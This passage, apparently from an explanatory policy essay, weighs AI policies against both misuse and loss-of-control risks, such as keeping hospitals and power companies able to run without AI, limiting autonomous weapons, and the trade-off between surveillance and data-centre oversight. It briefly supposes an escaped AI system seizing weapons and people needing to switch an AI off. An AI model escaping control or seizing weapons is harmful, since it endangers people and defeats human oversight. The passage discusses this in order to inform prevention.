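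Some policies would help against both kinds of catastrophe. Hospitals and power companies that can operate without AI would be better able to keep running during unrest or after people had to switch off an AI system. Limits on autonomous weapons would make massacres harder to carry out and leave an escaped system with fewer weapons to seize.

Other policies reduce one danger but increase another. Martin warns that surveillance to stop terrorists from misusing AI might be necessary at first and then expand into permanent political control. A government could also use it to find members of a minority, as the Chinese authorities have done in Xinjiang. Central oversight of AI companies carries less of this risk, since inspectors can examine a data centre without reading anyone's private messages. This trade-off becomes much harder to avoid if dangerous models run on ordinary computers, because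 inspectors would have to watch far more people.
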